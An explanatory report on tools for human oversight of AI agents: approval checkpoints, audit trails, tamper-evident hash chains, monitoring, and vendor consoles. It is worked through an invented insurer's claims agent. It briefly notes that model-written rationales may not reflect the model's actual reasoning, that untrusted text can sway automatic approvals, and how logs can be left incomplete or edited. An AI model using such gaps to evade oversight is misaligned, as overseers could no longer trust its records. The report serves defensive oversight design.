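# Who supplies human oversight and accountability tools for AI outputs

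## What counts as oversight and accountability tooling, and who can supply it?

Human oversight and accountability tools are the software, services and procedures an organisation uses to check its AI systems' outputs, record how they were produced, and show who is responsible for the results. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input, have increased the need for them. An agent can send an email or move money itself, so its mistakes can cause harm before anyone reviews them, whereas a chatbot's mistakes usually have to get past a reader first.

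The terms in this field are not settled. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the British government's technology department, DSIT, uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, whoever does the work. It also found that people in financial services preferred to speak of risk management and governance, so buyers and sellers may use different names for the same product. The word "tool" is used just as loosely. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) includes 75 statements of principle or similar documents among the 390 tools it catalogues for auditing AI.

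In a hypothetical case, a home insurer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 claims a month, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. Of those 200 claims, some are wrongly paid and others wrongly refused, and nobody at the insurer knows in advance which ones they will be. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work and acts on its outputs. An AI developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) trained the underlying model. A platform company, which builds AI into business software or cloud services, supplies the software in which the agent runs.

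The insurer Allianz already works along these lines. According to *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, Allianz fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a different process for Australian claims over food spoiled in power cuts, in which seven AI agents prepare each case and a person makes the payment decision. Neither article gives an error rate, and the 2% here is an assumption.

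### One claim, from model call to payment

A customer claims £900 for a carpet ruined by a leak and uploads a photograph and a plumber's invoice. The agent sends both to the developer's model, along with the insurer's instructions, in what engineers call a model call. The model returns a request for the policy, so the agent's software fetches it from the insurer's database (a tool call) and sends the text to the model in a second model call. The agent repeats this process to check for earlier claims and signs of fraud. The model then returns a recommendation to pay £900. The only remaining step is a tool call instructing the bank to make the payment.

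The recommendation happens to be wrong. The invoice describes a slow leak, and this policy covers only sudden ones.

A **review checkpoint** would sit just before that last call and hold the payment until a person approves, changes or rejects it. The timing matters because some actions are hard to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes review after the fact, intervention while an action is under way, and continuous monitoring of the system. It argues that review after the fact is not enough by itself where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A wrongly refused claim for emergency housing might meet that threshold, but a wrongly paid £900 hardly would. The paper also calls for software that traces which of the agent's planned steps depend on the held one and lets the others run.

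Reviewers cannot read every claim, however. At five minutes each, 10,000 claims a month would take about 833 hours, the work of five or six full-time staff. Reviewing them would also be poor training in vigilance, because the agent is right 98 times in 100 and a reviewer who approved every recommendation unread would be right just as often. Deployers therefore choose which actions to hold for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites four triggers from Singapore's guidance on agents: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Allianz's Australian scheme escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. Each choice leaves some actions unreviewed. If the invented insurer held only refusals and claims above £1,000, it would protect customers from wrongful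 refusals, but the £900 carpet claim would go through unread.

Two months later an employee notices the payment and asks what happened. The first thing to look for is the trace, the step-by-step record of this one run, with its model calls, tool calls and results. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines a broader record, the **audit trail**, as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events with the decisions of the people who authorised them. The paper illustrates the need with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators must find out which version of the model was running, which instructions it had and who had approved them. In many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads.

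Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose using a hash chain to detect tampering. Software computes a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any link after it. For the carpet claim, such a trail might show that a named manager approved a change to the policy look-up on the third of the month and that the agent never retrieved the exclusion clause afterwards. It would not prove that the change caused the omission. They say explicitly that a trail establishes the sequence of events, but that someone must still interpret cause and responsibility.

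*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied with policy, and attribute responsibility, which requires more than a log file. Allianz and Anthropic announced in January 2026 that they were jointly developing systems to log every decision, rationale and data source. The decisions and sources are facts about the run, but the rationales need particular care because a model generates them. Casper and colleagues cite research by Anthropic suggesting that such text does not always match the reasoning that produced the output.

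**Monitoring** checks across many claims whether the system is drifting, meaning that its behaviour or error rate is changing over time. The cause might be a new version of the model or a storm that brings in unfamiliar claims. Observability software collects traces and measures so that staff can see how the running system behaves. It can count delays, costs and refusals on its own, but to count errors it needs someone to determine what the right decision was. Suppose the true error rate rises from 2% to 3%. In a monthly sample of 500 re-examined claims, staff would expect 15 errors instead of 10, but chance alone moves that number by about three either way, so one month's figure is weak evidence of a change. With 2,000 claims, they would expect 60 errors instead of 40, with chance variation of about six, so the rise is much easier to detect. Where later events reveal the right answer, staff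 can re-examine fewer claims; managers at Allianz have dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes.

A **governance platform** is software that lists an organisation's AI systems, assigns responsibility for them, applies policies and gathers evidence of compliance. It plays no part in handling individual claims. The claims agent would have one entry there, with an owner, an approved scope and a date for the next review. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep assigning themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. In the same paper, regulators place responsibility on the deployer rather than the model vendor, and practitioners reply that deployers struggle to oversee every agent. Naming an owner in a register does not solve that problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning from a legal analysis by Fink that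 the human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

In an **independent audit**, a body with no stake in the system assesses it against stated criteria to test whether the company's account is true. Suppose the insurer tells its customers that the agent errs in 2% of cases and that a person reads every refusal. An auditor would draw its own sample of claims, decide them afresh, and search the audit trail for refusals without an approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar audits for the companies that build the most capable models, in which outsiders use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify safety and security claims. It warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. *Key Institutional Considerations for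 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each finding to a particular version, use and group of users. Findings would serve as evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what to do about them.

### The possible suppliers

Six kinds of supplier could provide the insurer with some of this tooling. A supplier is independent if it belongs to neither the developer nor the deployer of the system being overseen, regardless of who pays it.

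| Supplier | Part in the insurer's case | What it can see most easily | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Trained the model; may offer logs and approval functions | How it built and tested the model | Sells the model |
| Platform company | Runs the agent; may offer traces and access controls | What the agent does on its platform | Sells the agent software or hosting |
| Independent software firm | Sells monitoring software or a governance platform | Whatever data the insurer connects | Wants the insurer to renew |
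| Outsourced reviewers | Approve, change or reject held claims for a contractor | The claims and guidance the insurer sends | Earn fees from the insurer |
| Outside auditor | Tests the insurer's account | What the other parties disclose | Depends on who chooses and pays it |
| The insurer itself | Sets the rules, employs reviewers, may build its own tools | Payments, complaints and appeals | Wants cheap, fast and defensible decisions |

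One company can fill several rows, and most of the tools need more than one supplier. For an audit trail, Casper and colleagues expect the agent's developer to build the logging and the deployer to configure and protect it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software coordinating them has to keep the records coherent. For a checkpoint, the developer builds the means of pausing and the deployer decides when to pause. They conclude that no single actor controls the whole stack. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, and that it now falls almost entirely on users.

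Access to information limits what developers and deployers can each supply. Kalkar and colleagues separate upstream information, such as training data and test results, from downstream information, such as operating logs, complaints and records of human oversight. Developers hold the upstream information, and deployers hold the downstream information if anyone collected it. A deployer can also depend on a supplier for its own records. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for data requests, failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data.

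Developers therefore start with an advantage, and DSIT gives their closeness to the models as one reason they are the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain. But members of the public in its focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer. Outsiders have the most reason to doubt the suppliers with the most access, while an impartial supplier without access may have little to examine.

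### Independent tools and independent judgement

Suppose the insurer licenses monitoring software from a firm with no ties to the developer or the platform company. The insurer's claims manager chooses which claims to sample, decides what counts as an error, sets the alarm at 4% and is the only person who opens the dashboard. The error rate climbs to 3%, which means a hundred more wrong decisions a month, and no alarm sounds. Although the supplier is independent, a manager whose budget may depend on the agent's success makes every judgement about the tool's readings.

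*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the system's developer or the infrastructure provider. It distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority were never more than partly independent. The paper also reports the opposite arrangement in joint tests by government AI safety institutes, in which a participant ran tests that others had designed.

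Those cases come from research projects and public bodies, so applying them to an insurer is an analogy, but it still fits the example well. The insurer with the licensed dashboard holds both kinds of authority over how its own system is checked, and the software firm has supplied an instrument.

An auditor can also reach an independent judgement using the insurer's own software, provided the auditor chooses the claims, decides what counts as an error and is free to publish unwelcome results. The weak point is then the insurer's control of the records. An insurer with the only copy of a simple hash chain could alter an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian suggest anchoring the chain to an outside timestamping service, or having a neutral party run the ledger when several organisations contribute to it. An independent tool can therefore support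 the auditor's judgement by making it harder to alter the records unnoticed.

Product labels are a poor guide to these distinctions. One of the seven agents in Allianz's Australian system, the "audit agent", reviews the process, summarises the other agents' decisions and hands the summary to the employee who decides on payment. This may well help the employee, but the agent is part of the system under review. Researchers also differ in what they call independent. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues count a company's internal auditors as independent if they work apart from the product team, which is a looser standard than the one given above for an independent audit. They accept that such auditors often get better access and cooperation, but warn that internal audits can produce false assurance, or "audit washing".

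Their interviews with 35 practitioners also suggest a gap between evaluating a system and holding anyone to account for it. Of the 390 tools in their catalogue, most set standards or measured performance, and only two helped auditors communicate results to a wider audience. The insurer also can't tell from buying a tool whether its decisions have improved. To test the checkpoint, it would have to process similar claims with and without human review, have someone decide them all again from scratch, and count the errors in each group.

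## What do AI developers build into their own products?

The home insurer may not need to buy a separate oversight tool. AI developers and platform companies now include approval steps, logs and management consoles in their business products, and the insurer already pays at least one such company for its claims agent. These suppliers have a practical advantage because the software that carries out a tool call can also hold it back. However, they mostly supply settings, which someone at the insurer still has to choose.

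### How a review checkpoint works

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains how approvals work in the company's software kit for programmers who build agents. If the insurer built its claims agent with this kit, it could require approval for every use of the payment tool. It could instead write a short piece of code that checks each proposed payment and requires approval only for some, such as those above £1,000.

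When the model calls the payment tool, the kit checks this rule before running it. If the rule requires approval and nobody has decided yet, the kit holds the payment, adds it to a list of pending approvals and pauses the run at the end of that turn. The insurer's application then receives the list and a saved state from which the run can later continue. It can store that state in a database, shut the process down on Friday evening and resume the claim when a claims handler arrives on Monday.

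If the handler approves, the application passes the updated state back to the kit, which resumes from the same point and makes the payment. If the handler rejects it, the payment doesn't happen and the model receives a message saying so. The handler can write that message, for example to point out that the policy excludes slow leaks. A rejection blocks only that action, so the agent may next draft a letter to the customer. To stop the run there, the insurer's application would have to leave it paused permanently.

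The insurer decides what the handler sees on the screen. OpenAI's sample program shows the names of the agent and the tool and the details of the call, then asks for a yes or no. For the ruined carpet, the handler would see the claims agent, the payment tool and £900. To catch the mistake, the handler would also need the plumber's invoice and the exclusion clause, which appear only if the insurer's programmers build a screen that shows them.

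The kit also lets a handler approve a tool for the rest of the run with one decision, which saves time but allows any later payment in that run to go out without review. For some types of tool, code can approve or reject the call without a pause. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* allows "a person or policy" to make the decision, and its sample program for human review prints the name of each pending action and approves it. The program is only a demonstration, but if a company copied it into a live system, the software would record an approval for every pending action even though no person had reviewed it.

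If a claim waits in the queue so long that the insurer changes its agent in the meantime, the saved run may no longer work with the new version. OpenAI recommends recording the version each paused run belongs to and keeping two versions of the kit installed side by side. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises customers to make the system "fail closed", meaning the action stays blocked if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

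The same kit includes guardrails, which are automatic checks on an agent's input, its output, or what a tool is about to do. Input checks run only on the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only on the agent that writes the final answer. If the insurer used three agents in a row and the second one made payments, neither check would cover the payment. OpenAI therefore advises putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

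### Who decides which actions wait

Anthropic's version runs on the company's servers as part of a service called Managed Agents, and was still in beta in November 2026. Anthropic's *Permission policies* lists three settings for a tool: always allow, always ask, and "auto". Under "always ask", the session waits indefinitely for an answer, and a person who refuses can give the agent a reason.

Whether a tool needs approval by default depends on where it comes from. Anthropic's prebuilt tools, which include one for running commands on a computer, run without approval unless the customer changes the setting. Tools that the customer connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software, need approval by default. The policies don't cover custom tools, which run inside the customer's own application. So the £900 payment needs approval by default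 if the insurer reaches its bank through MCP, but if the insurer's programmers wrote the payment tool, they also have to write the approval step.

Under "auto", Anthropic's server assesses each call. It runs those it finds safe, refuses those it rates as high-risk, and pauses for a person when it reaches no conclusion. The customer can't override a refusal. The server also considers what the customer has asked for, including anything sent as a user message. Anthropic warns that untrusted text sent this way can get a call allowed. For example, if an insurer forwarded claimants' letters as user messages, a letter could help get its writer's own payment approved. Anthropic advises keeping "always ask" on any tool that the writers of untrusted text shouldn't be able to run without review.

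Employees can set up ChatGPT's workspace agents without programming, by describing a task in ordinary language and connecting the agent to apps such as email or a shared drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, actions that change something in an app are set to "always ask" by default. For some apps, the agent's builder can change this to "never ask". The builder can also add constraints, such as allowing emails only to addresses at the company's own domain. Constraints limit the requests the agent can send to an app, but they don't filter what the app sends back.

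Administrators have separate controls. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that they decide which apps and actions are available, who may build or publish agents, and which values an action will accept across the workspace. Within those limits, the builder decides whether anyone has to approve an action, and the builder may be the employee who wants the agent to save time. OpenAI sensibly advises administrators to settle their expectations for review, approval and rollback before they widely release agents that can change outside systems, but this leaves the work to the customer. None of these settings affects how carefully people read the approval prompts.

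The available controls also depend on the customer's plan. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise both include workspace agents. But according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, only Enterprise and Edu customers can control apps by role, while Business administrators can only turn an app on or off for the workspace.

### What the records contain and how long they last

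In the carpet case, an employee noticed the mistaken payment two months later. OpenAI keeps the logs in its Compliance Platform for 30 days, so its copy would have been gone by then. It tells customers who want to keep the logs longer to download them continuously. The platform is for Enterprise and Edu customers, so a company on the Business plan can build agents with approval steps but can't export the logs this way.

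For customers who do have it, the record covers the configuration of every workspace agent, every change to it and a trace of every run, according to OpenAI. The log files can't be altered after OpenAI writes them, and almost all events appear within half an hour. An insurer that collected the files from the first day could look up which version of an agent handled a claim and which apps it called. It could not do this for an agent running elsewhere on another company's model, because the logs cover activity in the ChatGPT workspace.

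Anthropic keeps some records much longer. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an interface through which a customer's own software can fetch an "Activity Feed", a list of who did what and when. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* gives the feed's retention period as six years. Claude Enterprise and developer console customers can both get the feed, but only Enterprise customers can also fetch the content of chats, files and work sessions. In an Enterprise organisation, only the Primary Owner can switch the interface on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Recording generally starts at that point and Anthropic doesn't fill in earlier activity, so a company that switches the interface on after an incident will usually find no record of the incident in the feed.

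Anthropic also offers a simpler export of audit logs, which covers the past 180 days. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, the export includes sign-ins, invitations, file uploads and similar events, but it identifies chats only by a code and omits their content.

| Record | Customers who get it | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compliance logs | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Workspace activity, including agents' runs and calls to apps | 30 days |
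| Anthropic audit log export | Claude Enterprise | Events, without the content of chats | The past 180 days |
| Anthropic Activity Feed | Claude Enterprise and developer console | Who did what, and when | 6 years |
| Claude chats and files | Claude Enterprise | Full content | As the customer's policy sets, unless a user deletes it sooner |
| Claude sessions on users' computers | Claude Enterprise | Prompts, answers and tool activity | 6 years by default |

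The gaps matter most for a system like the claims agent. A company that builds its own agent usually connects it to the model with an API key (a password for software), and Anthropic's compliance interface doesn't include the prompts and answers exchanged this way. The insurer would find administrative events there, but not the text that led to the £900 payment. If it had used Managed Agents, the transcripts would remain until it deleted them. Otherwise, it would have the text only if it had kept its own traces.

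Anthropic says its session transcripts also leave out the model's "thinking" text and the definitions of its tools, and that a placeholder replaces the standing instructions in sessions on users' computers. The interface also excludes use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The imaginary bank described by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian needed to know which instructions its chatbot was following, and a transcript without them would not show this. Anthropic suggests that customers store a digital fingerprint of each record it supplies, along with the time and source of the export, which would help show later that nobody had changed the copy.

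### Consoles for managing many agents

One developer's logs are of limited use to a company that uses agents from several developers. Microsoft's Agent 365, a console for managing agents from different developers, went on general sale on 1 May 2026. It lists a company's agents in one registry, shows their activity, and applies Microsoft's existing access, data protection and security tools to them. In this report's terms, it combines observability software with parts of a governance platform.

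Microsoft (2026) sells Agent 365 for $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, and also includes it in the Microsoft 365 E7 package. The widely sold E3 and E5 packages don't include it, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), but some of its security functions are limited without E3 or E5. If forty people at the insurer needed licences, the insurer would pay $7,200 a year, however many claims the agents handled.

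Agent 365 also covers other companies' agents, but it covers most fully those whose makers have adapted them to it. Microsoft's *Third-party agents* names 23 partners, including Box, Zendesk and the automation company n8n, and marks them all as listed and observable, although five were still "coming soon". Microsoft also offers a connection that copies agents on outside clouds into the registry. It lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie as supported, but the connection is in preview and Microsoft says customers shouldn't use it for live work. Microsoft (2026) planned a general release for July.

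Copying an agent into a list gives limited control over it. To connect a Google account, for example, Microsoft asks for permission to list agents, read their details and delete them. With those permissions, the insurer could find and delete a claims agent that one of its departments had set up without telling anyone, but could not hold an individual payment.

OpenAI announced a rival console, Frontier, on 5 February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reported that each agent would get its own identity and explicit permissions. OpenAI says that Frontier works with OpenAI's own agents and with those that customers build or buy from other vendors, and promises monitoring and detailed logs of agents' actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* reported that Frontier was first available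 only to selected companies, with no published price. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own product, and they are much less specific than its guides to approvals, so a buyer would want to see what a log entry for another vendor's agent contains.

Winks (2026), in *What Is AWS Agent Registry?*, reports that Amazon's registry became generally available on 31 August 2026 and that Google and Microsoft released similar ones within the same year. Winks was writing for Atlan, which sells data-governance software and so has an interest in pointing out what the registries lack. Still, Winks is right that Amazon's registry lets a company approve and find agents but does not check whether they are accurate, so a claims agent that gets 2% of its decisions wrong could have a complete and up-to-date entry.

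### What thirty agents documented at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 widely used agents on the same 45 points, from pricing to emergency stops, using information public by 31 December 2025. It started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without software engineering. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a web browser, and thirteen were business platforms for automating work, including products from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and HubSpot.

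Ten of the 30 agents gave users detailed traces of their actions and showed the model's reasoning. Another six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. This gap matters because businesses are the customers most likely to have to explain a decision to someone else.

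Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none despite working autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. The insurer could then have to halt thousands of sound claims to stop a single bad one.

Approval steps varied just as much. ChatGPT Agent asked the user before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, worked on its own after receiving instructions. Six business platforms, including Google's Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, could run agents that started when an email arrived or a database changed, with no person involved during the task.

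Outside testing was rarer than any of these features. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and documented tests for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Most developers of business platforms treated safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. Such a certificate might reassure the insurer that its customers' details were safe, but it would not show how often an agent misread a policy.

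These figures count what companies had published, and missing documentation doesn't prove that a feature is missing. The researchers wrote "none" only where they had confirmed that a feature didn't exist, and "none found" where they had found nothing. They ran no experiments on the agents, so a documented stop button might still work badly. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, so some of the gaps may reflect companies that didn't reply.

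Several entries in the Index would probably look different now. OpenAI's workspace agents, which it documented in April 2026, ask by default before changing anything and leave a trace of every run. Customers in Microsoft's early-access programme can monitor n8n's agents from Agent 365. Microsoft lists a similar connection as "coming soon" for Manus, which had tied for the least safety information in the Index, with one field out of eight. These features improve traces and monitoring, but they have little bearing on the figure for outside testing, because giving customers access to logs doesn't mean that an outsider has tested the product.

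The Index also shows that nearly all 30 agents relied on models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers that have their own models. Staufer and colleagues point out that a price change, an outage or a drop in safety at one developer could therefore affect many products at once, but also that evaluators benefit because they can concentrate on a handful of models. Nine of the agents let customers choose between model developers, which makes it easier to switch. But a company that buys agents from three vendors to spread its risk may still be relying on the same model for all of them.

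### Where the platform leaves the guardrails to its customer

Most deployers use these models through another company's product, and the builder platforms in the Index tended to leave the choice of safeguards to the customer. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's own AgentKit generally offered optional guardrails and published little about any built-in protection. Seven of the thirteen business platforms described how customers could set up guardrails but described no way to contain an agent that went wrong. Consumer products more often came with limits on what their tools could do, or with defences against malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

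Staufer and colleagues look most closely at HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-management software. Its Breeze platform lets a business create agents by filling in ready-made templates. The user setting up an agent chooses whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can work in the background without approval. Breeze limits agents mainly through the tools they may use and the roles of their users, and does little to check what they write or decide.

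There are good reasons for this arrangement. HubSpot can't know whether a customer will use an agent to tidy up a mailing list or to answer complaints about a refused refund, and a rule strict enough for the complaints would make tidying the list very tedious. The agents also work mostly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside it. But the customer has little information with which to do the job. Breeze chooses the model automatically, always from OpenAI, and the customer cannot inspect how it behaves. HubSpot disclosed that an outside security firm, PacketLabs, had tried to break into the system, but not how the test worked or what it found.

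Staufer and colleagues say that the finished agent is a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it, and that neither can see everything the other contributed. If a Breeze agent gave a customer the wrong answer about a refund, HubSpot could say that the business had written the instructions and switched off approval. The business could reply that it had never seen how the model behaved, and that HubSpot had documented no way to stop the agent once it was running.

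## What do independent software firms sell?

The insurer could also buy oversight software from a firm that makes neither its model nor its claims agent. Developers and platform companies each see part of a claim, and an outside product can combine those parts. But the outside firm starts with no data, so its product can show only what is available where the insurer connects it. How much others should trust the resulting records depends on who wrote them.

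### The main products

LangChain's LangSmith and the open-source Langfuse are examples of observability software. Both also help with evaluation, which means testing an agent's answers against a standard. The insurer could run each new version of the agent on 200 old claims on which experienced handlers agree, and see which decisions get worse. Some products use a second language model to grade the answers, which costs little, but someone then has to check that model's grading.

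*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) names both products among the tools that help a cooperative operator find faults. It argues that such tools assume that the logs can be changed and that the same party writes and reads them. This design is fine for fixing bugs but helps less in a dispute with a customer, who has no reason to trust the insurer's own log.

Credo AI and OneTrust sell governance platforms. For the insurer, such a platform could turn a rule like "a person reads every refusal" into tasks, assign each task to an employee and store the evidence that the employee uploads. It would show at once if evidence was missing, but it is less good at telling strong evidence from weak. It would accept a screenshot of the approval setting as readily as a count of refusals that nobody had approved, although the count is stronger evidence. *Auditable Claims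 about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of its runs shows what it did.

A gateway is a program that sits between a company's software and the AI models it uses. The claims agent sends its model calls to the gateway, which forwards them to the model's developer, keeps a copy and returns the answers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, does this for models from many developers and can cap what each team spends. A gateway can also block calls.

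Pretxt, a start-up that launched its product in November 2026, checks an agent's actions against a company's rules while the agent is working. According to Wheatley (2026), in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, the founders chose not to use a second language model as a judge because that adds delay, cost and guesswork. Pretxt's engine is "near-deterministic", so it should nearly always give the same verdict on the same action, and Pretxt says it is up to 60 times faster. Speed matters if every payment has to wait for the check, but it doesn't measure how many wrong payments get through. A rule requiring the agent to fetch the policy's exclusions before paying would have stopped the £900 carpet payment, but someone at the insurer would have had to think of that rule and write it beforehand.

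Other tools send outputs to human reviewers. LangSmith, for example, has annotation queues where reviewers score an agent's runs against questions the company sets. The runs in these queues are already finished, so reviewers could discover the carpet mistake but not prevent it. Preventing it would require a review checkpoint in the software that makes the payment.

The number of errors reviewers see depends largely on how the software chooses claims for the queue. Suppose reviewers have time for 500 of the 10,000 monthly claims, and 200 of the 10,000 are wrong. A random 500 would contain about ten of the errors. If the software picked the 500 most doubtful claims instead, and these included half of all the errors, reviewers would see 100. The insurer would still need to sample some claims at random, because reviewing only doubtful claims would reveal little about the errors in claims that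 looked fine.

### How outside software gets its data

One method is to add code to the application. The insurer's programmers insert a few lines wherever the agent calls the model, fetches a document or uses a tool, and those lines send a record each time they run. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian published a free version of this design, in which small "emitters" send records to a store that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

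Code added to the software can capture more detail than any other method. It can record the agent's search of the policy, the sections returned, and the claims handler's decision. But it captures nothing where it hasn't been installed, so an agent built by another department could go unrecorded. What it captures also depends on the data the surrounding software passes to it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents a gap of this kind in SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent. Its software accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its own rejection. It dropped rejected replies this way in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved records looked complete and orderly, and monitoring code that only copied them would have reproduced the gaps.

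A gateway gives the insurer the full text of every model call that passes through it, whichever department built the agent. For the carpet claim, it would record the policy text that the agent sent to the model and the model's request to pay £900. It would not record the search that missed the exclusion clause, because that search ran between the agent and the insurer's own database. It also would not show whether the bank paid, unless the insurer put another gateway in front of the agent's tools. A programmer with a separate API key can bypass the gateway unless the insurer blocks direct connections to the model's developer.

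Outside software can also collect records through the developer's export interface, within the limits on content and retention described earlier. These records arrive after the event, so software that relies on them can't stop a payment. Their advantage is that the insurer's own agent software didn't write them. In one set of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' own log exactly.

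### The carpet claim as a trace

The invented trace below compresses the carpet claim into eight fields. A real one would list each model call and tool call separately.

| Field | Entry for the carpet claim | Where outside software could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 | Any of the three methods |
| Model version | The developer's exact version name, with version 12 of the insurer's instructions | Gateway for the model's name; added code for the number of the instructions |
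| Input | Customer's description, photograph, and plumber's invoice for a slow leak | Added code or gateway |
| Documents retrieved | Policy section on water damage | Added code; gateway once the text goes to the model |
| Tool call | Pay £900 to the customer's account | Added code, or a gateway in front of the payment tool |
| Output | "Water damage is covered. Pay £900." | Added code or gateway |
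| Reviewer | None | Added code, or the insurer's approval system |
| Decision | Paid automatically under the rule for sums up to £1,000 | Added code, or the insurer's claims system |

An investigator can use the time and the model version to work out which software, instructions and policy wording were in force. The version name has to be exact because a developer may update the model behind a general product name. The invoice in the input describes a slow leak, which should have decided the claim.

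The mistake is in the list of documents, which has one entry and should have two. The trace doesn't mark the second as missing, so a reader who doesn't know that the policy also has a section of exclusions would see a complete record of a covered claim.

The output and the tool call can differ, although they look the same here. If the model had recommended £900 and a software fault had caused a payment of £9,000, a trace with only one of those fields would not have shown the fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore record what the model proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result in three separate fields. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and partly because the provider's contract may forbid logging it.

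Separate fields also make records easier to search. In tests on simulated workloads, a search by field for the decisions of automatic safeguards returned only relevant entries, while a plain text search returned about 13 relevant entries in every thousand results.

The last two fields show that a rule allowed the payment, so no person misjudged this claim. If someone had reviewed it, their name alone would prove little. Bindschaedler and colleagues also record when the person approved the action and what the approval request displayed, and they recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to that specific action. Otherwise a handler could approve £90, the agent could pay £900, and the record that a person had approved a payment would still be true.

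Zhao illustrates this point with an invented case. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window, and the agent's log records the click. But the firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue an approval naming the recipient and the file, and the server has no such approval on record. The firm's statement is therefore false under its own policy, although the user may well have meant to send the email. Even a proper approval would not show what the person who gave it had understood.

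### What chained fingerprints can show

Someone might be tempted to edit the carpet trace if the insurer later found it embarrassing. A toy version of the hash chain described earlier shows which edits such a chain exposes. To calculate each new record's fingerprint, the toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the number in the new record, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from zero.

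| Record | Number recorded | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim received | 900 | 27 | 27 |
| Documents retrieved | 1 | 77 | 78 |
| Payment made | 900 | 21 | 31 |

If an employee changes the number of documents from 1 to 2, to suggest that the agent had read the exclusions, the record's fingerprint should become 78, but the log still has 77. If the employee corrects that too, the payment record's fingerprint should become 31, but the log still has 21. If the employee replaces every fingerprint to the end of the chain, the log has no visible fault, and only someone who had kept the original final fingerprint, 21, elsewhere could detect the change.

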